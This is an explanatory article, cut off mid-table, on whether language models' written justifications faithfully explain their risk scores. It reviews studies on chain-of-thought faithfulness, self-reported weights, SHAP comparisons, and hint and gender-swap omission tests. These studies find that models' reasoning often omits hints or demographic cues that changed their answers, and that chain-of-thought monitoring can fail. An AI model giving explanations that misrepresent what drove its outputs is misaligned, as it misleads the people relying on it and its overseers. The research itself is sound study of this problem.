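# Do a language model's written reasons explain its risk ratings?

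## What would it mean for a written reason to explain a number?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by producing words likely to come next. People now ask these programs to rate risks, such as how likely a borrower is to default, how urgently a patient needs care, or how probable some event is. The reply usually contains a number and a short written justification, and most readers take the justification as an account of where the number came from. Researchers have devised several ways to test whether that is true, but any such test first requires defining what it means for a written reason to explain a number.

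Take an invented loan application. The applicant is 29, wants $15,000 over four years for home repairs, earns $3,600 a month and already pays $1,550 of that toward other debts. She missed two payments in the past year. She has worked for the same employer for six years, and the form includes her postal code. A lender pastes all this into a model and asks for a default-risk score from 0 to 100, where higher means riskier, with reasons. The model returns 72 and three sentences:

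> The applicant missed two payments in the past year, which is the strongest warning sign. Existing debts take 43 percent of monthly income, leaving little room for a new loan. Six years with the same employer lowers the risk somewhat.

The written reason describes the applicant accurately, and a loan officer could have written it. It may or may not explain why the model gave a 72.

### How a model writes a number

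Models write in small units called tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single digit. At each step the model takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and adds one token to the text; then the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, which *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

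Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The software usually chooses the token at random, weighted by these probabilities. In the procedure that *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) describes, each possible token gets a part of the range from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability. The software draws a random number in that range and chooses the token whose part contains it.

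Language models generate numbers the same way. Some models, including Llama-2-7B, treat each digit as a separate token. Suppose such a model is writing a loan score, and the first digit has a probability of 0.5 of being 7, 0.3 of being 6 and 0.15 of being 8. If, after a 7, the probability that the next digit is 2 is 0.4, the chance of a score of 72 is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 (ignoring the small chance of a further digit). If the model had sampled a 6 first, the lender would have seen a score in the sixties for the same applicant.

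The written rating is one draw from a distribution, so a reason needs to explain the distribution. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) estimated this distribution by having Llama-2-7B continue each of many number series 100 times. They also found that they could recover the mean and spread of those 100 answers fairly well from the model's internal activations before it wrote any digits. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeMoE* that the full distribution holds information about uncertainty, which is lost when the model gives only a single score. Details in the application can explain why a rating is about 72 rather than about 60, but the difference between 72 and 71 may come only from random sampling, in which case a justification can't give any further reason for it.

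### Reasons before the number and reasons after it

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token depends only on the text before it, so the three loan sentences can influence the score only if they come first. They are then part of the text from which the model computes the probabilities of 7 and 2. If they come after the score, they are an after-the-fact explanation, written to fit both the application and the 72 that the model has already produced.

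*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a survey task. Three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters played US residents and answered questions about nearby affordable housing on four-point scales. The models answered matched prompts with no explanation, with an explanation after the choice, and with an explanation before it. The table gives the share of choices made with an explanation that differed from the matched choice made without one.

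| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Qwen's and Gemma's choices hardly changed when the explanation came last, so chance variation between runs must be small, and most of the shift in the right-hand column comes from writing reasons first. Phi-4's results are harder to interpret. A fifth of its choices changed even when the explanation came after the choice, so the explanation itself cannot have caused those changes. They may be due to chance, since every run was an independent generation, or to the request for an explanation, which appears in the prompt before the choice. With reasons first, 15.3% of Phi-4's choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so averages would have hidden the instability.

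Having the model write its reasons before the rating also narrows the distribution of ratings. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o score chatbot answers from 1 to 9 and examined the probability it gave each score. The standard deviation averaged 0.103 of the scale's length without an explanation and 0.039 after a brief one. On the lender's scale, that would be a drop from about 10 points to about 4. They interpret this as the model committing itself to one line of reasoning. But they measured the spread after only one explanation per case, and a different explanation might have led to an equally narrow distribution around another score. A narrow spread after one explanation is therefore weak evidence that the rating is stable.

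Reasoning written before the rating can affect it, but doesn't necessarily do so. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning.

Another problem is that many current commercial models write a long chain of thought that the user never sees. According to the *Reasoning models* page of OpenAI's developer documentation, customers who use the company's models through the programming interface pay for these reasoning tokens but cannot see them. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning, and on many of its models returns nothing unless the developer asks. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of OpenAI models on 22 human-rights cases, the hidden reasoning averaged between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens per case, more than the visible reply, and under one of the three prompts the summary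 came back empty half the time.

In the loan example, the three sentences may appear above the 72 in the visible reply even though the model had already written 72 in its hidden reasoning. In that case, they are an after-the-fact explanation, even though they come first in the reply.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction most of this research relies on. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and it can be one without being the other. In the paper's example of the worst combination, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. A lender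 is in a similar position, particularly where the law requires it to tell applicants why it refused them.

The *stated reasons* for a rating are the factors, directions and weights given in the written explanation. The *actual basis* is the factors that change the rating when someone changes them, and how much each one changes it. The explanation is faithful if the stated reasons match the actual basis.

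A written reason cannot fully match the computation behind a rating, because three sentences cannot cover every small influence on a computation this large. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ask only that the text include the key factors, and they admit that nobody has a precise criterion for "key". Nobody can observe the decision process directly either, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies can disagree.

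Plausibility is much easier to achieve. The three sentences in the loan reply would sound just as plausible if the 72 were a 60 or an 85.

### Four claims in one

"These reasons explain this 72" bundles together four claims that can fail separately.

One is about which factors mattered. The sentences mention missed payments, debt and job tenure, so a reader will infer that these moved the score and that her age and postal code had little or no effect. Another is about direction: missed payments and debt pushed the score up, and long tenure pulled it down. A third is about weight. The words "strongest" and "somewhat" imply a ranking, with missed payments at the top and tenure well below. The last is about why this mixture of bad and fairly good signs produced a score of 72 rather than, say, 60 or 85.

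Suppose the lender changes one detail of the application at a time, resubmits each version many times, and averages its scores. The average is 52 without the missed payments, 57 with hardly any debt, and 75 with a brand-new job. The stated reasons then have the right factors, directions and order of importance, though she would still have to vary age and postal code to rule out their influence. If the averages for missed payments and debt had instead been 68 and 45, the factors and directions would still be right, but the word "strongest" would be wrong.

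Even a correct ranking leaves the figure open. Imagine, for simplicity, that the model adds up points from a starting score. A real model need not work like this, but the arithmetic makes the gap easy to see:

| Starting score | Missed payments | Debt | Job tenure | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +14 | +9 | −3 | 60 |
| 40 | +20 | +15 | −3 | 72 |
| 40 | +28 | +20 | −3 | 85 |

The same three sentences fit every row. They include neither a starting score nor a way to convert words like "strongest" into points on the scale, so a reader cannot work out the number from the reasons.

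Explaining the weights and the figure is mostly a problem for numerical outputs. Suppose the lender had asked for a yes or no, and the model refused every application it would score above 50. All three rows would then produce the same refusal, with no figure to explain. The weights would also be nearly impossible to detect. Removing the missed payments lowers the score from 72 to 52, which is still a refusal, so a yes-or-no test would show no effect from the most important factor in the application. A researcher can estimate the probability behind a yes or no by sampling, but the written answer doesn't include that probability, and nobody expects the justification to account for it. Yes-or-no tasks therefore provide evidence about whether a model's text includes the right factors, but little evidence about whether the model weighs them as described.

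### Two routes from the application to the score

When a model writes its score after reasoning, the text it is continuing contains both the application and the reasoning. The application can therefore affect the 72 through the reasoning. For example, the model works out that $1,550 is 43 percent of $3,600 and writes that down, and the written percentage raises the score. The application can also affect the 72 directly. The applicant's age might add six points when the model writes the digits, even if the reasoning never mentions age.

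The two routes can operate in the same reply, so it is not enough to show that a model needed its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model making a diagnosis, which may have to convert laboratory values into familiar units step by step in writing, but then let the patient's age change the result in a single pass. They tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and counted the reasoning as necessary when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. On a hard diagnostic task with many possible answers, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that met this condition, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. The models were choosing diagnoses rather than giving ratings, but the direct route does not depend on the form of the output.

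The "at least 19%" figure describes a collection of answers. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis in 60% of runs when the record includes the patient's sex and in 45% when it does not. The difference is 15 points out of 60, so on the assumptions of Bürger and colleagues, at least a quarter of the correct answers depended partly on that entry. The experiment does not show which answers those were. Similarly, by resubmitting the application, the lender can learn how the model treats applications like this one but cannot prove that the missed payments produced this particular 72.

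The direct route also separates helping to produce an answer from accurately describing how it was produced, which people tend to conflate when they speak of an explanation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts a chain of thought that works as computation, meaning that it helps produce the answer, with one that works as rationalisation and only accompanies an answer already fixed. A chain of thought that helps produce the answer can still describe the process inaccurately. For example, it can raise the loan score from 60 to 72 and leave out the six points that came from age. An after-the-fact explanation has no effect on the score, but it may happen to list the right factors in the right order, as an outside analyst familiar with the model might. That explanation is faithful by the definition above, but nothing ensures that such explanations match how the score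 was produced, so the next one may be wrong.

### What such outputs look like in practice

Formats in real use differ considerably in how much of the four-part claim they attempt. Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, asked five models to read posts from an online forum, write a brief reason under each of six screening questions, and then rate severity from 0 to 6. For one post, three models gave 6, one gave 5 and one gave 4. Each rating matched the most serious question to which the model had, in effect, answered yes. Unlike the loan score, these ratings had a rule behind them, because the prompt tied each question to a severity level. A reader can therefore work out each rating from the reasons and see that the models disagreed about the answers to the questions.

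In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Visa Research reversed the task. They gave five models five levels of merchant risk, from very low to very high, and asked for a rationale for each level, covering matters such as fraud and refunds. The same models then graded the rationales from 0 to 10 on accuracy, clarity, consistency, completeness and usefulness. High marks show that a rationale is sound and professional, but they cannot be evidence of faithfulness, because the models did not produce the risk levels they were explaining.

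The reply most similar to the loan reply comes from intensive care. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, gave GPT-5.5 Thinking the records of 216 patients with a ruptured brain aneurysm. The model estimated the risk that part of the brain would later lose its blood supply. It replied with a risk category, a probability from 0 to 100, a confidence level and, last, a label marking each of five clinical domains as supporting the prediction, contributing nothing notable, or being inconsistent with it. The labels show the factors and their direction, but not how much each factor counted or how the model got from the factors to the probability.

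The researchers ran everything three times for 20 of the patients. The probability moved by 3.9 points on average. Agreement between runs, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.887 for the risk category and ranged from 0.499 to 0.847 for the five domains. The stated reasons were therefore less repeatable than the rating. This may be partly because each domain had only three possible labels, so a borderline domain could easily change label, and each run also had its own hidden reasoning. But a doctor who asked twice about the same patient could well have received nearly the same number with a different set of reasons.

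## Does the model weigh the factors as it says it does?

A lender can check the words "strongest" and "somewhat" in the loan justification by changing one detail of the application at a time and comparing the average scores. Researchers have run larger versions of this test. They vary the input to estimate how much weight a model gives each factor, then compare those estimates with the weights the model reports. Agreement ranges from no better than guessing to a correlation of about 0.75, but the studies asked models to describe quite different things.

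### Recovering the weights

Preeclampsia is a disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure. Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models*, measured how eight chatbots weigh the factors that predict it. They produced 129 descriptions by writing one of a low-risk pregnancy and changing one factor at a time, such as the mother's age or blood pressure. Each chatbot estimated the probability of preeclampsia requiring delivery before 37 weeks for every description.

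The researchers converted each probability p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), to compare effects on small and large risks. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 67% each add about 0.7 to the logit, because they roughly double the odds. A regression on the converted answers then gave each chatbot one coefficient per predictor. The coefficient's sign shows the direction of the factor's effect, and its size is the factor's weight.

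The researchers compared these coefficients with those of a validated clinical model. GPT matched the clinical model's direction on 20 of 22 predictors, while Mistral matched it on only 11. Weights agreed less well than directions. Even Claude's coefficients, which came closest, explained only 59% of the variation in the clinical model's. Gemini gave almost no weight to blood pressure, which has the largest coefficient in the clinical model.

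These results don't measure faithfulness, because the researchers did not analyze the chatbots' written explanations. A chatbot can depart from clinical practice and still describe its own practice accurately. But the recovered weights could be used to test faithfulness by comparing them with the reasons a chatbot gives. For example, if Gemini had named blood pressure as its main reason, these coefficients would have contradicted it.

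The coefficients are rough. The researchers submitted each description once, so the coefficients include any sampling noise in the answers. They also apply only to descriptions close to the low-risk pregnancy, and they cannot show how factors combine because the researchers changed one factor at a time.

### SHAP values

Combinations matter because they can make a factor's weight depend on where the test starts. Suppose a model rates four loan applicants who differ only in their debt and payment history:

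| High debt | Late payments | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 45 |
| Yes | Yes | 70 |

High debt alone raises the safest applicant's rating by 10 points, and late payments alone raise it by 25, for a total of 35. Both together raise it by 50. For the riskiest applicant, removing only the debt lowers the rating by 25 points and removing only the late payments lowers it by 40, for a total of 65. The totals differ because the model adds an extra 15 points when an applicant has both problems.

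SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, resolve this by averaging over the orders in which the factors can be added:

| Order | Points from debt | Points from late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 10 | 40 |
| Late payments first | 25 | 25 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 17.5 | 32.5 |

The two values add up to 50, the full increase from 20 to 70. In effect, each factor gets the points it adds alone plus half of the 15 shared points. A justification would match these values if it ranked late payments first and gave debt about half as much weight.

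The calculation is the same with more factors. Let v(S) be the rating when only the factors in the set S are present. The SHAP value of factor i is the average of v(S with i added) − v(S) over all possible orders of the factors, where S contains the factors that come before i. With 21 factors there are about two million possible sets, so researchers sample a few orders. They also have to decide what it means for a factor to be absent, since every applicant has some income. They usually fill in values from typical cases and average the resulting ratings.

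SHAP values are an imperfect standard for judging an explanation. A model that always added 17.5 points for debt and 32.5 for late payments would have the same SHAP values for the riskiest applicant as the model in the table. The explanation that debt matters more for people who pay late would describe the model in the table better than its SHAP values do. Filling in missing values can also create impossible applications. A lender's form may include a credit grade from A to G and a finer sub-grade such as A1 or G4, and replacing one without the other can produce an A-grade applicant with sub-grade G4.

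### Small models on financial data

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP values to test four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models estimated the probability that Polish companies would go bankrupt, that borrowers would repay their loans, and that finance workers in Hong Kong would fail to renew their licenses. The researchers computed SHAP values for 250 cases per task. For each case, they added the factors in four random orders and filled in the factors not yet added with values from five typical cases. A loan application with 21 factors took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model calls, and the whole study took about 1.3 million.

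They reduced each factor to a single direction by correlating its values with its SHAP values across the 250 cases. They labeled a correlation above 0.1 positive, one below −0.1 negative, and anything in between neutral. In separate prompts, they gave the model the factor's name and asked it to choose from the same three labels, with or without a brief explanation. The table shows how often the two labels agreed over 47 numerical factors, averaged across the tasks.

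| Model | Label only | Label with brief explanation | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 0.55 |

Picking labels at random would score 33% on average, but with only 47 factors it could easily score anywhere from about 20% to 47%. So only Gemma clearly did better than guessing.

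These results are poor, but they provide little evidence about written justifications, because the models never wrote any. The prompt for the probability requested only the number. The prompt for the labels included no case or rating, and its question was "What impact do you think this feature will have on the classification task?" That is closer to a question about finance than about the model's own behavior. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the wording of factor names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes to reduce this effect.

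The question is also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, the "positive" outcome was bankruptcy. A "positive" label for high earnings may have meant that they are good for the company, which the scoring would have counted as a mistake. In the loan task, the positive outcome was repayment, so both readings lead to the same label. When also asked for a brief explanation, the four models together matched 25 of 48 directions on loans but only 29 of 80 on bankruptcy. The bankruptcy factors were accounting ratios, which are more obscure than the loan factors, so the ambiguity may not explain the whole gap.

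The ROC-AUC column gives another reason to doubt the SHAP values. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. On single tasks, the models scored between 0.43 and 0.67. A model can predict badly and still weigh its factors consistently, but weak predictions make it more likely that many of the SHAP values reflect noise. The researchers did not measure how much those values would change if they used other typical cases or more orders, and they list this as a limitation.

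The same group had earlier used a format much more like the loan reply. In October 2025, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters loan records from the lending platform LendingClub. Each model gave a probability of repayment and only then a brief explanation. The comparison with SHAP values, however, again used directions from separate prompts, and it covered only two factors. For sub-grade, all three models gave the right direction. All three also answered that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. Lending textbooks would support that answer, but it was wrong about Gemma, whose SHAP values rose at high ratios, meaning that heavy debt made its estimate of repayment more favorable.

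Larger models have similar problems. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (Li, Xu and Li, 2025) tested how well nine models, including GPT and Gemini models, could rank the factors in 15 decision tasks by importance. It compared each ranking with the effects of leaving factors out. Some models predicted accurately but ranked the factors wrongly, and only a few did both well. These rankings describe a model's behavior over a set of cases, so even a correct ranking may not fit the justification for a particular applicant.

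### Weights that a model cannot guess

All of these tests have a problem when a model uses conventional weights. If it weighs late payments heavily and says they matter a great deal, its answer may come from general knowledge about lending rather than knowledge of how it weighs them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to use random weights.

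They invented the tastes of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For every character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher total

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and ceiling heights are comparable. The researchers then trained both models on 50 choices per character. The training examples showed which option the character chose, but never the weights.

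The researchers then measured which weights the models had learned. Each model made 50 new choices for every character, and the researchers used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted those choices. They needed many varied choices because the weights can't be worked out from a single yes or no. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

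Finally, in separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute, telling them not to give their choice. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at r = 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

General knowledge can't explain this result. Most people prefer larger condos, but the random weights were as likely to favor small ones. The researchers also put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the new weights, and their answers correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models couldn't have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, because they made those choices in other conversations.

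A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in the learned weights. Some of the rest may be measurement error, because 50 choices are not enough to estimate five weights exactly.

The researchers then trained the models to report their weights. They used the correct weights for half of the characters as examples, tested the models on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For comparison, the highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

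The training also improved the models' reports about choices for 100 new characters, whose tastes the researchers had not taught them. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more relevant to risk ratings, because nobody deliberately sets the weights that an ordinary model uses to rate a loan. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's untaught tastes probably resemble common ones, so it could again guess many of the answers from general knowledge. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. A model that prefers quiet appliances should report a negative weight for noise, but without the training it might give noise a high positive number to show that noise matters.

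It is also unclear how the models produced accurate reports. They may have had some access to the process behind their choices, or the training on choices may have separately taught them to choose small condos for Macbeth and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes small condos. Plunkett and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The difference matters to a lender if a model's ratings can change while its descriptions of them stay the same, for instance after later training.

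### Weights and rules given with the answer

Plunkett and colleagues asked about weights separately from the choices, but a lender gets the rating and the reasons in one reply. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such replies in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* The task was record matching, which means deciding whether two database entries, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B answered yes or no on ten datasets and scored how much each field of the two entries contributed to the answer.

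To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of fields, then larger shares up to 90%, and measured the model's accuracy each time. If the scores are right, accuracy should fall sharply as soon as the top fields are removed. The researchers summarized each test as the area under the accuracy curve, where a smaller area means better scores. The area averaged between 0.15 and 0.32 for the models' own scores, depending on the model and the prompt, and between 0.03 and 0.09 for two methods that calculate scores by repeatedly altering the entries.

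A removal test favors these two methods because they also work by changing fields and recording how the answer changes. Their results still show that more accurate rankings existed than the ones the models gave.

The models' scores also depended on the prompt. The researchers used a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. They compared the rankings of fields from each pair of prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.66, so two prompts put about 65% to 83% of field pairs in the same order. A list of weights from one prompt may therefore not hold for another. This doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful, because a new prompt may change how the model decides as well as how it explains the decision.

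Claude's scores were also much less faithful for entries it matched incorrectly than for those it matched correctly, unless the prompt included worked examples. GPT-5 and Llama showed almost no such difference. If the same happened with loans, the justification would be least reliable for the applicants the model had misjudged.

The scores were still useful, however. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid method that uses the model's scores to choose which fields to alter. It was nearly as accurate as the full methods and needed much less computation. Stated weights can therefore be a good first guess at the actual ones, even when they are too inaccurate to rely on alone.

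In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete rule instead of a list of weights. They gave it twenty sets of points on a plane, in patterns such as circles, stripes and spirals. For each set, the model saw 160 points with their classes and classified 40 more. It returned its predictions, then an explanation and a formula for the rule it had used. The researchers could then draw the boundary the formula implied.

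The model classified ten of the twenty sets well, but for four of those ten it gave a rule that did not fit the true pattern. In the other ten sets, neither its predictions nor its rule fit. Only the four sets with good predictions and a wrong rule are clear evidence of unfaithfulness. The researchers compared the rule with the true pattern, not with the model's predictions, so in the ten failures a wrong rule may have accurately described wrong predictions.

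Another of their experiments suggests why. On the same kinds of patterns, the model agreed at 91% of locations with a method that gives each new point the class of the nearest known point. A model that works this way compares cases instead of applying a formula, so any neat formula it writes is at best an approximation. On real tables with more columns, even the best of 252 standard methods matched only 64.8% of the model's predictions. The experiments used unlabeled columns of numbers, whereas a model rating a loan can also draw on what it knows about debt and income. Still, a short list of reasons may sometimes be wrong because the model's behavior can't be described briefly.

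### Weights in ordinary prose

Most justifications contain neither scores nor formulas. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for explanations in ordinary prose and applies it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models wrote their reasoning before answering each multiple-choice question. A helper model, GPT-4o, listed the main facts in each question and rewrote the question with one fact removed or replaced. The researchers collected 50 replies to each version.

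They measured a fact's effect by how much the distribution of answers changed when they edited that fact. If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and Q(y) is its probability after the edit, the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

Σ Q(y) × log(Q(y) / P(y))

The measured effect of editing a fact is 0 when the model's answers don't change. If the model splits evenly between two answers before the edit and gives one of them 90% of the time afterward, the effect is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). The helper model also counted how often the explanations gave each fact as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these counts and the effects, so it is higher when the explanations more often mention the facts with larger effects.

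The researchers tested 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

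The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but individual questions show how explanations can misrepresent what influenced an answer. One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any fact on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

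A question testing for bias described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which of them was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that nobody could tell, and explained that the story was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help, although the story was just as ambiguous. The references to wealth had evidently made it more cautious. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that discourages models from judging people by social group.

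How often a text mentions a fact is only a rough measure of the weight the text gives it. The loan justification mentions missed payments and job tenure once each, so this test would assign them equal stated weight, despite the words "strongest" and "somewhat". The test can also underestimate the influence of facts that overlap. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing just one may change nothing, and an explanation that cites both will then look unfaithful even if the model relied on both. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are correlated, and suggest removing several at once.

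### What separates the good results from the bad

More capable models did not consistently describe themselves more accurately. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported their weights about equally well, GPT-3.5 scored at least as high as its successors in the test of ordinary prose, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong rules for patterns that it classified correctly. The four small models tested on financial data did much worse than GPT-4o, but they were given only a factor's name, while GPT-4o was given the options and reported a number for each attribute's weight in its own choice.

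GPT-4o also had a simple method to describe, because it had been trained to add up five attributes with fixed weights. Five numbers could describe that method almost completely. A loan application may have 21 factors, several of which overlap, and if their effects depend on one another, no list of weights will describe the rating exactly.

Training on accurate reports has the best evidence behind it, because Plunkett and colleagues compared the same models on the same task before and after the training. But they knew the correct weights for their training examples because they had chosen them. A lender would have to teach a model artificial preferences first, as the study did, or estimate the weights the model uses on real applications and train on those, which the study didn't test. The study also tested only choices between two options, so we don't know whether the improvement carries over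 to a 0-100 score.

When a model weighs factors conventionally, a match between its stated reasons and its actual weights is only weak evidence that it can describe those weights. A justification that puts missed payments first will often be right, because models learn from text in which missed payments are a leading sign of default. Such an explanation can still be useful, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations help predict a model's behavior. But testing whether a model can describe its own weights requires factors that it weighs unusually, such as heavy debt in Gemma's case, where the conventional answer was wrong.

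None of these studies tested a reply like the loan example, in which a leading model gives both a numerical rating and a justification. Cristofor and colleagues recovered weights from leading models' numerical ratings but did not examine their explanations. Teofili and colleagues had leading models state their weights with each answer, but the answers were yes or no. Combining the two designs would show whether the words "strongest" and "somewhat" match the number of points each factor contributed to the rating of 72.

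## Does the reasoning mention everything that moved the rating?

The justification for the loan score of 72 leaves out the applicant's age and postal code, so a reader will assume that neither made much difference. Researchers check this assumption with an omission test, because the justification gives no weight for either factor that they could compare with its actual weight. They change something that should not affect the answer, and if the answer changes, they check whether the written reasons mention its influence.

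### How the test works

Suppose the lender submits the application 50 times as it stands and 50 times with the age changed from 29 to 49. The scores average 72 at age 29 and 66 at age 49. The lender then repeats the first batch, and the average is 71.5. Rerunning alone moves the average by half a point, so nearly all of the six-point gap comes from age. The lender then reads the 50 justifications from the first batch. If only five mention age, the model omitted it from 90% of them.

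The repeat batch measures the noise floor, how much the result varies when the prompt stays the same. Without that batch, the lender could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of age.

Anyone reading the justifications has to decide what counts as a mention. "The applicant is 29" only repeats the form, whereas "her age adds to the risk" gives age as a reason for the score. Researchers define a mention differently, and the rates they report depend on the definition.

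If changing a factor changes the rating, the factor influenced it. To find out whether the written reasoning omits that factor, someone also has to read the reasoning, which most studies of ratings have not done.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to multiple-choice prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the method to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

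*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on twelve reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user and a clue in the question's metadata. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Some newer models therefore acknowledged hints much more often than the two that Anthropic tested, but others did not.

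Young's keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in the models' thinking in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are usually much shorter than the thinking and leave out most of its content. In either case, a lender whose provider hides the reasoning sees only the answer, which is less likely to mention the hint.

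These rates may not carry over to ratings, because a hint gives the model a complete answer to copy, while an applicant's age can only raise or lower a score.

### Gender in emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, carried out the first half of the test on ratings. Many emergency departments rate patients on a five-level scale, from 1 for someone who needs resuscitation to 5 for someone who can wait. The researchers turned records from a Boston hospital into 9,368 short patient descriptions and paired 9,346 of them with a copy that swapped the patient's gender and first name. For example, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became "DeShawn, 59-year-old male", with the same abdominal pain, rapid breathing and vital signs.

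Five models rated both versions under four conditions, producing 374,275 ratings. The standard prompt asked for a level and a brief justification. A second prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third told the model to ignore demographics. The fourth condition used the standard prompt but removed the patient's name, age and gender. The table shows, for three of these conditions, the share of pairs in which the two versions received different levels.

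| Model | Standard prompt | Name, age and gender removed | Step-by-step reasoning |
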